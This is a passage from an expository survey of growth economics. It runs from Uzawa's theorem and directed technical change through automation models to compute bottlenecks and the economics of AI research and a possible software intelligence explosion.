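Innovation may account for part of the difference. Suppose energy makes up 4 percent of costs and its price doubles relative to other prices. If firms cannot substitute at all, energy's share of costs rises to nearly 8 percent, which raises the return on energy-saving research. Once new techniques have halved the energy needed per unit of output, the share returns to 4 percent. A comparison of only the start and the end would show energy use per unit of output halving as the price doubled, with an unchanged cost share, as if the elasticity of substitution were 1.

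John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson built and estimated a model of fossil fuel use and directed technical change in 2021. Like Casey and Horii, they distinguish between short-run and long-run substitution, and they derive conditions under which the long-run elasticity between energy and the other inputs is 1. According to Casey and Horii, the 2021 estimates imply that even a large change in the trend of energy prices changes the share of spending on energy only modestly, so the long-run elasticity is not far from 1. This finding supports the idea that innovation responds to scarce energy. It supports Casey and Horii's theorem less directly, because Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson group the inputs differently than the theorem requires and emphasize that their long-run estimates are imprecise.

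### One condition for several growth rates

With a third input, technical change can augment two inputs at once, as in the first row of the table above. The theorem still determines both rates of augmentation if no input has an elasticity of substitution of 1 with capital.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and the third input is 1, the theorem determines only a weighted sum of two growth rates, so one cannot tell from balanced growth alone whether progress is improving machines, land or both. The same would apply to a third input in AI research, such as human researchers working alongside AI labor and computing power, if its elasticity of substitution with the input that keeps pace with output were 1.

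Something else has to determine the point on that line. If the growth rates of technology were set outside the economy, they would satisfy the condition only by coincidence. Casey and Horii (2022), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem and Capital-Augmenting Technological Change*, an earlier version of their paper, therefore let firms choose among research on three inputs. If $B$ grows too slowly, the composite becomes scarce relative to effective labor, and firms do more research on capital. In their simulations, the economy converges to balanced growth from a wide range of starting points, although more slowly than in the standard model. Unlike in Acemoglu's two-input model, capital-augmenting progress never stops. Uzawa's theorem does not determine its rate, which depends on the costs and profits of each kind of research.

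## 2017 to 2025: Automation, cheaper machines and labor that can be accumulated

Casey and Horii can reconcile balanced growth with ever cheaper machines only if some input has an elasticity of substitution with capital of exactly 1. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017), in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa*, had already proposed an explanation that does not depend on land or energy. In their US data, the price of investment goods fell by 2.0 percent a year relative to consumption goods from 1947 to 2013, and the price of equipment alone fell by 3.8 percent a year. Growth still looked balanced, although $\sigma$ between capital and labor appears to be below 1.

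### Schooling that keeps pace with machines

The average schooling of American-born workers has risen for more than a century, so people accumulate education much as they accumulate machines. If effective labor could grow faster whenever machines became cheaper, the puzzle might disappear.

If education simply multiplies labor, so that a graduate counts as, say, one and a half workers, Uzawa's theorem applies to educated labor as it did to raw labor. With $\sigma$ below 1, balanced growth is still impossible if machines keep getting cheaper or better. More schooling would only make output and capital grow faster together.

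Grossman and colleagues show that education must instead be more complementary to capital than raw labor is. Additional capital must raise the marginal product of schooling by a larger percentage than it raises the marginal product of labor. Their production function, with $K$ measured in units of output, is

$$Y = F\!\left(D^{a}BK,\ D^{-b}AL\right), \qquad L = DN$$

Here $N$ is the population, $D$ is the fraction of their lives people spend at work rather than at school, and $a > 0$ and $b > 1$ are constants. $B$ rises when machines get better or cheaper. More schooling lowers $D$, which shrinks the first term and raises the second, so it acts like progress that augments labor and depletes capital.

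People choose the schooling that maximizes their lifetime earnings. Another year of school raises the wage but leaves less time to earn it. As effective capital grows, the return to schooling rises and people stay in school longer. In the long run, $D$ falls at the rate $g_B/a$, which keeps $D^aB$ constant. Capital's share is then $(b-1)/(a+b-1)$.

Suppose $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 11, so that capital's share is one third, and machines get 2 percent cheaper each year. Then $D$ falls by 0.1 percent a year. If people initially spend 12 years at school and 48 at work, people a century later spend 16.6 years at school and 43.4 at work. Cheaper machines add 1 percentage point a year to the growth of output per person.

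At any given level of schooling, $\sigma$ is still below 1, but once people have adjusted their schooling, output is a Cobb-Douglas function of effective capital and effective population, much as it is in Charles Jones's 2005 model once firms have changed techniques.

The model's weak point is its production function. Grossman and colleagues prove that technology must have this form along the path if schooling keeps rising, capital-augmenting progress continues and capital's share is constant. They admit this is a knife-edge condition and compare it to the assumptions about preferences that growth models need anyway. Their model replaces an elasticity of exactly 1 with two constant exponents, so it still relies on a special technology, although people's own choices now keep growth balanced.

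They also solve a more realistic version with overlapping generations and slowly changing education, in which capital's share rises if machine prices start to fall more slowly. A slowdown of one percentage point a year, which the International Monetary Fund measured for the period after 2000, could account for much or all of the rise in capital's share since then. When they let firms direct their research as in Acemoglu's model, progress generally augments both capital and labor. So Acemoglu's result that capital-augmenting progress dies out depends on a labor supply that does not respond to the amount of capital.

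### Automation as labor-augmenting progress

Machines also take over work that people used to do. Joseph Zeira modeled this in 1998 with a Cobb-Douglas function in which the capital share equals the share of tasks that machines perform. Automation then raises both the capital share and the growth rate, which contradicts Kaldor's facts. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) makes the tasks complements instead.

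Output in their model requires a large number of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of $\sigma$ below 1 between them. A unit of labor can do one unit of any task, and so can a unit of capital once the task has been automated. If machines do a fraction $f$ of the tasks, each automated task gets $K/f$ units of capital and each remaining task gets $L/(1-f)$ units of labor. Leaving out progress that raises all output equally, this gives

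$$Y = \left[f\left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Collecting the terms in $f$ turns this into the CES function from before, $F(BK, AL)$, with

$$B = f^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad A = (1-f)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

With $\sigma$ below 1, both exponents are negative, so a rise in $f$ lowers $B$ and raises $A$. Automation therefore augments labor and depletes capital. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50 to 60 percent, $B$ falls from 4 to 2.8 and $A$ rises from 4 to 6.25.

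Automation spreads the same stock of machines over more tasks, so each automated task gets fewer machines. Workers have fewer tasks left, so each remaining task gets more labor. Because the tasks are complements, spreading capital more thinly matters more than using it in more tasks. Automation still raises output as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labor, because plentiful machines then replace scarce workers. If $\sigma$ were above 1, automation would augment capital and deplete labor.

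Automation raises capital's share, because effective capital becomes scarcer relative to effective labor. Capital accumulation lowers it. The two effects cancel if

$$g_f = (1-\sigma)(1-f)\,g_k$$

where $g_f$ is the growth rate of $f$ and $g_k$ is the growth rate of capital per worker. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and capital per worker growing by 2 percent a year, $f$ must grow by 0.5 percent a year when machines do half the tasks, but by only 0.1 percent when they do 90 percent of them.

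This rule keeps the shares constant, but growth can still change. With a constant workforce, output grows at $g_T + f g_K$, where $g_T$ is the rate of progress that raises all output equally. If $g_T$ is zero, output grows more slowly than capital, and growth falls toward zero. If $g_T$ is 1 percent and capital grows about as fast as output, growth is about 2 percent a year when $f$ is one half and 2.5 percent when $f$ is 0.6. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth accelerates as long as automation follows this rule.

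Automating a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year gives constant growth in the long run. $1-f$ then shrinks at a constant rate, so $A$ grows at a constant rate, while $B$ falls toward 1 and stops changing. In the example economy, the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, households save 24 percent of output, and machines wear out at 5 percent. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, $A$ grows by 2 percent. The table starts with no automation and keeps the capital-output ratio at its long-run value of 3:

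| Years | Tasks that machines do | $B$ | $A$ | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 4.0 | 4 | 8% |
| 139 | 75% | 1.8 | 16 | 19% |
| 230 | 90% | 1.2 | 100 | 27% |
| 461 | 99% | 1.0 | 10,000 | 33% |

In the last row, people do only 1 percent of the tasks but earn two thirds of all income, because those tasks are essential and workers are expensive compared with the machines that do everything else. William Baumol described the same pattern in 1967, when he observed that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy.

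This pattern does not hold if automation is very fast. In the example, if machines took over more than about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, capital accumulation could not keep up, and capital's share would approach 100 percent.

The balanced path also requires that machines never improve at the tasks they already do. If they improve, effective capital grows faster than output and capital's share falls. Aghion and colleagues consider this assumption too extreme, since a combine harvester is clearly better than an early tractor. They suggest that better machines might raise $B$ exactly as fast as automation lowers it, but do not explain why the two rates would match. They also treat the pace of automation as given because they think too little is known to model it.

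### Better machines and wider automation

Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, build a model around that suggestion. Workers never become more productive at any task. All progress takes place in machines, which take over new tasks and improve at the tasks they already do. With $Z$ as an index of the average quality of machines, and leaving out constants, output is

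$$Y = F\!\left(\left(\frac{f}{Z}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}K,\ \ (1-f)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}L\right)$$

Capital's share is $f/Z$, so automation raises it and better machines lower it. If $f$ and $Z$ grow at the same rate, both the share and the multiplier on $K$ are constant. If machines also take over a constant fraction $q$ of the remaining tasks each year, the multiplier on $L$ grows at the rate $q/(1-\sigma)$. Progress is then purely labor-augmenting, as Uzawa's theorem requires, even though all of it comes from automation and better machines.

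With $\sigma$ at 0.5, suppose machines improve by 4 percent a year at each task they already do. Their output gets cheaper, but people buy only a little more of it, so each automated task's share of spending falls by 2 percent a year. If capital's share is one third, this lowers it by 0.67 percentage points a year. Suppose also that machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If a new machine at first costs as much as the workers it replaces, it takes over their share of spending, which is 1 percent of labor's two thirds, or 0.67 points. Capital's share therefore stays at one third, and output per worker grows by 2 percent a year.

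In this example, capital's share returns toward one third on its own, so the two kinds of progress don't need to match by coincidence. If the share were 40 percent, better machines would lower it by 0.8 percentage points a year and automation would raise it by only 0.6. This result does require inventors to always automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks, however few are left.

$f$ can never exceed 1, so with a capital share of one third, $Z$ can never exceed 3. Growth still continues forever, because workers concentrate on ever fewer tasks and use ever more machines for the rest. Individual machines can also improve forever, because new ones that are barely better than workers keep the average down.

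Labor's share falls if automation speeds up or if machines improve more slowly. Workers do worst when new machines are only just cheaper than labor and old ones no longer improve. Output per person then keeps growing, but wages stay the same.

Jones and Liu fit their model to American data from 1947 to 2019. They find roughly balanced progress until the early 1990s, a burst of automation with low-quality machines between 2000 and 2010, and slow but balanced progress since. They infer two unknown series, $f$ and $Z$, from two observed ones, output per hour and labor's share, so the model could match almost any history, and the result is more an interpretation of the data than a test of the model.

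Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, offer more direct evidence that progress occurs in machines. In their growth accounting for key sectors of the American economy, capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. Better machines therefore account for most productivity growth, and automation helps mainly by shifting more tasks to fast-improving machines. They call their numbers preliminary. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the paper, automation accounts for around half of past economic growth.

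### When machines can do all of labor's work

In these models, some tasks always need people, and those tasks limit output. Charles Jones (2026) calls these tasks weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens once machines can do all of labor's work. People build robots out of saved output, like any other machine, so labor itself becomes an accumulable input. The simplest case treats robots and people as perfect substitutes:

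$$Y = BK + AL$$

where $L$ counts only human workers. Human labor no longer limits output. In the long run, output grows at the rate $sB - \delta$, where $s$ is the saving rate, even without technical progress. With 24 percent saving, 5 percent depreciation and robots that produce half their own cost every year, growth is 7 percent. If $B$ also rises, growth gets faster every year. Firms have a strong reason to raise it, because research favors the more plentiful input when $\sigma$ is above 1.

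Labor's share of income falls toward zero. If it starts at 67 percent and effective capital grows 4 percentage points a year faster than effective labor, it falls to 21 percent after 50 years and 4 percent after a century. Trammell and Korinek describe one exception, in which machines can reproduce themselves without people but consumer goods are still made from labor and capital with a Cobb-Douglas production function. Growth can then be rapid while labor's share of income in the consumer sector stays constant.

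Robots need not improve for this to happen. Suppose a robot that does one worker's job costs 10 units of capital, and that production is Cobb-Douglas with one third of income going to equipment. Firms start to build robots once they have more than 5 units of equipment per worker, because 10 more units of equipment would then add less output than one more worker. The example economy has 3 units per worker. If that figure grows by 2 percent a year, robots become profitable after about 26 years.

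### Wages

A falling share of a much larger output can still mean higher wages. The outcome depends on how closely machines replace people:

- If robots and people are perfect substitutes, the wage equals $A$. It grows at the rate of labor-augmenting progress, however many robots there are.
- If they are close but imperfect substitutes, workers gain from the abundance of machines. With $\sigma$ at 2, a doubling of output through capital alone raises wages by 41 percent.
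- If robots compete with workers for equipment, wages can fall. Suppose that robots can produce goods on their own, while workers need equipment, which receives one third of the income in their sector. When robots become twice as productive, investors move capital out of that equipment, and wages drop by 29 percent.

With only two inputs and constant returns, more effective capital can never lower the wage. Wages can fall in the third case because better robots add to effective capital but also leave workers with less equipment, so they act like progress that depletes labor. Wages rise in this case only if $A$ grows more than half as fast as robot productivity.

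Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated automation that reaches every task within a finite time. In their simulation, wages first rise, as in the models with complementary tasks, and then fall and settle at a low level. Trammell and Korinek find the early rise robust, but point out that the final level depends on how productive people will be compared with machines that can do everything, which cannot be estimated from past data.

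Some demand for human work may survive even if machines can do it equally well. People may prefer human caregivers, athletes or clergy. Motor vehicles replaced horses in most uses, but people still spend money on horses.

### Land as the last limit

Once people can accumulate both machines and labor, the inputs they cannot accumulate are land and other natural resources. Suppose land has a Cobb-Douglas exponent of 0.05 and general technical progress raises output by 1 percent a year. Before full automation, with a constant population and a capital exponent of one third, output grows by 1.5 percent a year. When machines can do all the work, 95 percent of income goes to inputs that grow with output, and growth reaches 20 percent a year. The rule from Uzawa's theorem still holds, with land in place of labor, because in this Cobb-Douglas case general progress of 1 percent a year is equivalent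 to land-augmenting progress of 20 percent.

The limit on land makes the outlook for wages worse. Suppose robots and people are perfect substitutes and robots get 2 percent better each year, while people do not. Savers require a constant return on each robot, so in the long run the price of a unit of work must fall by 2 percent a year, and wages fall with it. If robots and people are imperfect substitutes and all progress augments capital, wages rise only if land's share is smaller than $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and people. With a land share of 5 percent, wages would fall only if $\sigma$ were above 20, which would make machines almost perfect replacements for people.

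If resources are complements to everything else, as Di Maria and Valente assumed for ores, the limit is much stricter. Resource owners would eventually receive nearly all income, and output could grow only as fast as resource-augmenting technology. Trammell and Korinek consider this limit distant. They put the resource share of income below 5 percent, with no clear upward trend, and note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the earth receives from sunlight.

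The low resource share is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Trammell and Korinek themselves suggest, past resource-augmenting progress may have kept it low. If $\sigma$ between resources and other inputs is 0.5 and effective capital grows by 20 percent a year while effective resources grow by 3 percent, the resource share rises from 5 to 50 percent in about 17 years. Growth would slow well before then unless research shifted toward saving resources. Another input could become scarce first, such as computing power, which limits growth in a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo.

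## 2025: AI labor and compute in the places of capital and labor

In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), computing power determines how fast the whole economy grows, but it could limit AI research much sooner. AI systems already do part of the thinking and coding in that research, and companies can run more of them whenever the software improves. But the ideas still have to be tested in experiments, which need chips. If experiments are hard to replace, AI labor may play the role that machines play in Uzawa's theorem, with computing power in the role of workers.

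### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research as a kind of production. One input is cognitive labor, which means thinking, coding and planning. The other is experiment compute, the computing power that runs the experiments. With the symbols slightly changed and a constant left out, their equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi}\,F(E, N)^{\lambda}$$

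$A$ now measures the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work a given amount of computing power does compared with the starting date. $E$ is experiment compute and $N$ is the number of AI researchers. The function $F$ combines $E$ and $N$ into research effort, with constant returns to scale and a constant elasticity of substitution, like the CES function for capital and labor.

The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects further progress. If $\phi$ is 1, a given research effort raises $A$ by the same percentage every year. If $\phi$ is 0, it adds the same amount every year, so raising $A$ from 2 to 4 takes twice as much effort as raising it from 1 to 2. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At $\lambda = 0.5$, four times the effort only doubles the pace of progress.

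AI researchers run on computing power too:

$$N = \frac{A\,K}{c}$$

$K$ is now the inference compute that runs the AI systems acting as researchers. The constant $c$ is the compute each of them needs with the software of the starting date. If each needs ten chips at first, a company with 100,000 inference chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If $A$ doubles, the company can run 20,000 on the same chips, and they improve the software faster. Whitfill and Wu also count human researchers and assume that AI systems can replace them perfectly.

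### AI labor as the accumulable input

The research equation becomes familiar in a simple case. Let $\phi$ be 0 and $\lambda$ be 1, and suppose the company never buys more inference chips. Then $dA/dt$ equals $F(E, N)$. Multiplying both sides by $K/c$ turns software efficiency into numbers of AI researchers:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{K}{c}\,F(E, N)$$

This equation has the same form as the one for capital when households save a fixed fraction of output and machines never wear out. New machines equal output times the saving rate, and new AI researchers equal research output times $K/c$.

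| Growth model | AI research |
|---|---|
| Output | Research output, the yearly gain in $A$ |
| Capital | AI labor, $N$ |
| Labor | Experiment compute, $E$ |
| Saving rate | $K/c$ |
| Depreciation | None |

Whitfill and Wu remark that software suited to a small model may work poorly for a larger one, so $A$ may also depreciate as companies train larger models.

The correspondence is an inference from comparing the two equations, not a published result. Tadepalli (2026) comes closest to stating it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, where he writes that the feedback through AI labor, which he calls effective compute, "echoes the positive feedback from capital in a standard growth model."

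Uzawa's argument now carries over almost word for word. Suppose that from some date $T$ onward $A$ grows at a constant rate $g$. The yearly gain in $A$ then also grows at $g$, and so does AI labor, because $K/c$ is constant. If experiment compute grows at a different rate $g_E$, constant returns imply that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = F(D_tE_t,\ N_t;\ T)$$

where $D$ starts at 1 and grows at the rate $g - g_E$. $D$ is experiment efficiency, the research value that a company gets from a unit of experiment compute. If software efficiency triples every year while experiment compute is fixed, the company has 27 times as many AI researchers after three years, and each experiment chip must yield 27 times as much research value.

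Actual progress must take this form only if $\sigma$ differs from 1 and the cost shares of the two inputs are constant. Suppose that experiments and AI researchers run on the same kind of chip, so that a chip costs the same in either use. Each input's cost share is then the fraction of the chips it uses, and balanced growth means that the company always gives the same fraction of its chips to experiments.

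### Software progress when experiments do not improve

In the growth model, saving alone cannot keep output per worker growing, because each additional machine adds less. AI labor has the same problem if $E$ and $D$ are fixed. Whitfill and Wu worked out when software would nonetheless improve explosively, with growth that speeds up without limit while all compute stays the same. In their conditions, $\gamma$ is the weight of experiment compute in $F$:

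| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Result if $\phi = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma < 1$ | $\phi > 1$ | Research output hits a ceiling and percentage growth fades |
| $\sigma = 1$ | $\phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1$ | Percentage growth fades, but there is no ceiling |
| $\sigma > 1$ | $\phi + \lambda > 1$ | Growth settles at a constant rate |

The last row resembles the economy in which robots substitute perfectly for workers and accumulation alone sustains growth. In the first row, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then have set off an explosion too.

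These conditions change if experiment efficiency $D$ rises in step with $A$. Both effective inputs, and therefore research effort, are then proportional to $A$. The equation reduces to $dA/dt = \text{constant} \cdot A^{\phi+\lambda}$, so the conditions for explosive growth no longer depend on $\sigma$. The growth rate of $A$ is constant if $\phi + \lambda$ is 1, and growth is explosive if the sum is higher. A shortage of experiment compute therefore stops an explosion only if $D$ does not keep pace with $A$.

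### When ideas get harder to find

For other values of $\phi$ and $\lambda$, the growth rate of $A$ is $A^{\phi-1}F^{\lambda}$. It stays constant only if research effort grows at the rate

$$g_F = \frac{1-\phi}{\lambda}\,g_A$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the slower-growing of the two inputs, effective experiment compute or AI labor, determines the long-run growth rate of research effort. That input must therefore grow at $(1-\phi)/\lambda$ times the growth rate of $A$.

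The inverse ratio, $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$, measures the returns to research. When growth is constant, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring $r$ this way. Its rough figures have software efficiency and research effort each tripling every year, so $r$ is about 1, the same as in the simple case where $\phi = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.

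If $r$ is not 1, AI labor does not grow at the same rate as research effort by itself. If $r$ is 0.8 and inference compute is fixed, AI labor grows at only 80 percent of the rate of research effort on a path with constant growth. It falls behind, like capital in the model of Li, Huang and Zhou, where each additional unit of investment yields fewer machines. To prevent this, the company would have to add inference chips or find another way to get more from its AI researchers. If $r$ is above 1, AI labor grows faster than research effort, and with $\sigma$ below 1 its share of costs shrinks.

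Cunningham and colleagues also report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that inference compute and experiment compute both grow at this rate while software efficiency, $A$, triples every year. AI labor then grows $3 \cdot 3.3$-fold, or about tenfold, a year. Experiment compute grows only 3.3-fold, so experiment efficiency must triple every year to keep the ratio between the two effective inputs constant. Because the growth in chips raises both inputs equally, the required growth rate of experiment efficiency equals the growth rate of $A$.

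Keeping the ratio constant is a stricter goal than keeping software progress steady. With $r$ at 1, software efficiency can go on tripling as long as the slower effective input also triples, and experiment compute already grows slightly faster than that. The ratio would then drift, and most of the additional AI researchers would add little. The table gives the growth in experiment efficiency that a yearly tripling of $A$ requires in the long run, with $\sigma$ below 1:

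| Returns to research, $r$ | Slower effective input must grow | Experiment efficiency, if experiment compute grows 3.3-fold | Experiment efficiency, if experiment compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | no growth needed | 3-fold |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | no growth needed | 1.7-fold |

In the top row, even ninefold gains in experiment efficiency would not be enough if inference compute were fixed too, because AI labor would only triple. In the middle row, experiments need to become more efficient only when the supply of chips slows down. If experiments became three times as efficient anyway, both effective inputs would grow tenfold a year and software progress would speed up.

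### A ceiling on the pace of research

Tom Davidson quantified the case without such gains in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he calls rough. He presents the argument that a shortage of compute would stop an explosion, then explains why it does not convince him.

The argument uses a CES function with equal weights on compute and cognitive labor. Davidson writes its exponent as $\rho$, which equals $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, so negative values mean that the inputs are complements. With compute fixed at today's level and research proceeding at today's pace, multiplying AI labor by $n$ multiplies the pace by

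$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is negative, the term with $n$ vanishes as AI labor grows, and the pace approaches $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$. At $\rho = -0.2$ this ceiling is 32, or about 30 times today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Pace with 10 times the AI labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
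|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of $\rho$ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. The second row corresponds to an estimate of about 0.7 for $\sigma$ in American manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research institute, had cited that estimate as evidence that any acceleration would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

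The ceiling applies to the absolute pace of research, so percentage growth eventually fades. Suppose software efficiency is tripling each year when a company's compute stops growing, with $\rho = -0.2$, $\phi = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and all cognitive labor comes from AI systems. The next table compares constant experiment efficiency with experiment efficiency that rises as fast as $A$:

| Years | $A$, constant experiment efficiency | Yearly growth at that point | $A$, experiment efficiency rising with $A$ |
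|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 101% | 3 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 47% | 27 |
| 5 | 13 | 30% | 243 |
| 10 | 33 | 15% | 59,049 |

After ten years without better experiments, research runs at about four times its original pace, far below the ceiling. Growth has still fallen to 15 percent a year, because each percentage point of growth takes 33 times as much progress as it did at the start. The shortage of compute therefore slows growth long before the ceiling does.

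### Davidson's replies

Several of Davidson's objections concern the value of $\sigma$. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply cognitive labor many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1, and Charles Jones attributed this to the time firms need to find new techniques. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks instead of years.

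He adds that the estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. But if greater ability only makes each AI researcher equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, it raises research output through the same function, and the ceiling stays the same. The ceiling can rise if that ability also helps them learn more from each experiment.

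Another argument is that the ceilings are implausibly low. Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could speed up software progress by less than a factor of ten, and somewhat hard to believe that the limit is below 30. On this basis he puts $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0. This is an intuition, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling. He also says that the exact value within this range makes little difference until cognitive labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table already shows a threefold gap between −0.2 and 0 at a thousandfold increase.

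His argument most relevant to Uzawa's theorem is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and experiments can come to need less compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same compute. In the research equation, this is a rise in $D$.

Davidson considers the reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative. Whitfill and Wu give this idea a formula, in which the number of such experiments is

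$$E_{\text{frontier}} = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

$K_{\text{res}}$ is research compute, and $K_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used to train the company's leading models. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments at one thousandth of full size, $x$ is 1,000. Software gains do not raise the ratio of $K_{\text{res}}$ to $K_{\text{train}}$, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient by the same factor. More chips do not raise it either if training runs grow as fast as research compute.

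In this version, the input that cannot be accumulated does not grow, and only $x$ can augment it. If AI labor grows tenfold a year, $x$ must do the same to keep the ratio constant. An experiment that needed one thousandth of a full training run this year would have to work with one ten-thousandth next year, and one hundred-thousandth the year after.

Davidson replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, software progress would have slowed. The argument is strong against the view that labor cannot replace such experiments at all, but weaker against moderate complementarity, because research staffs grew during the same years and could have made up for some of the loss.

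Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That range allows for the possibility that compute becomes a bottleneck early.

### Restrepo's economy, where compute sets the pace

Restrepo reaches a firmer conclusion about growth under a different assumption about AI software. In his model, computers can eventually do every kind of work, and the compute that each kind requires falls to a final value above zero, after which better software cannot reduce it further. Total compute grows at a constant rate $g_Q$ that does not depend on anything else in the model.

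Scientific work raises the economy's technology, $Z$, according to

$$\frac{dZ/dt}{Z} = Z^{-\beta}\,G$$

where $G$ combines all kinds of scientific work and $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas get to find. This is the research equation with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 1 - \beta$. Restrepo assumes that every kind of scientific work is essential for progress. Computers therefore end up doing at least some of each kind, and scientific output becomes proportional to the compute that society devotes to it. Technology and output then grow at the rates

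$$g_Z = \frac{g_Q}{\beta}, \qquad g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

If compute grows by 20 percent a year and $\beta$ is 2, technology grows by 10 percent and output by 30 percent. Output growth does not keep accelerating unless compute growth does.

This economy has no feedback from software to AI labor. Progress in $Z$ makes all production more efficient, but it does not reduce the compute an AI scientist needs, so the number of AI scientists grows only with the number of chips. In the research equation, $N$ would be proportional to $K$ rather than $A \cdot K$. Whether a company in the next few years resembles Restrepo's long run or Davidson's explosion depends on how far AI researchers are from the minimum compute they need.

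The rule from Uzawa's theorem still holds in Restrepo's economy. Compute takes the place of labor as the input that grows more slowly than output, and technical progress makes up the difference. In the example, output grows by 30 percent, compute by 20 percent and compute-augmenting technology by the remaining 10.

Restrepo also calculates how an economy should divide its compute between science and production. With the same numbers, plus a discount rate of 2 percent and logarithmic preferences, science should get about 31 percent in the long run. It should get more while technology is still behind the level that the available compute could support.

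Restrepo's formula for technology also applies to a laboratory whose experiments never become more efficient. With $\sigma$ below 1, plentiful AI labor and no progress in $D$, software efficiency grows at $r$ times the growth rate of experiment compute ($r$ is $1/\beta$ in his notation). If $r = 1$ and chips grow 3.3-fold a year, $A$ would also grow 3.3-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues use. This is weak support for the model, because their value of $r$ comes from the same figures.

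*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a forecast on this assumption. It predicts the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its main model treats experiment compute as the only input to software research and assumes that training compute grows at a similar rate. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. With human researchers added to the model, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

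### Nothing requires balance

Uzawa's theorem applies only to balanced growth, and AI research has no long record of it like the one Kaldor described for rich countries. Cunningham and colleagues regard the steady historical pace of software progress as a reasonable benchmark, but they do not expect growth to stay balanced if AI systems start speeding up their own improvement. An explosion is unbalanced by definition, and so is the path in the table with constant experiment efficiency, where growth falls from 200 to 15 percent in ten years.

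The theorem cannot rule out either outcome, and a company could have plentiful AI labor, poor experiment efficiency and disappointing growth for years.

Experiment compute is also less fixed than labor. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which more capable AI systems raise a company's revenue, or the output of the whole economy, which pays for more chips. In the long run, chips are capital like any other machine. If the supply of experiment compute rose as fast as AI labor, Uzawa's rule would require no progress in experiment efficiency. The analogy fits best over a few months or years, when a company cannot quickly add chips but can quickly improve its software.

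### Human researchers as a third input

If AI researchers can perfectly replace human researchers, as Whitfill and Wu assume, human researchers soon have almost no effect on the calculation. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 1,000 AI researchers, and AI labor grows tenfold a year. After three years, humans supply 0.1 percent of its cognitive labor.

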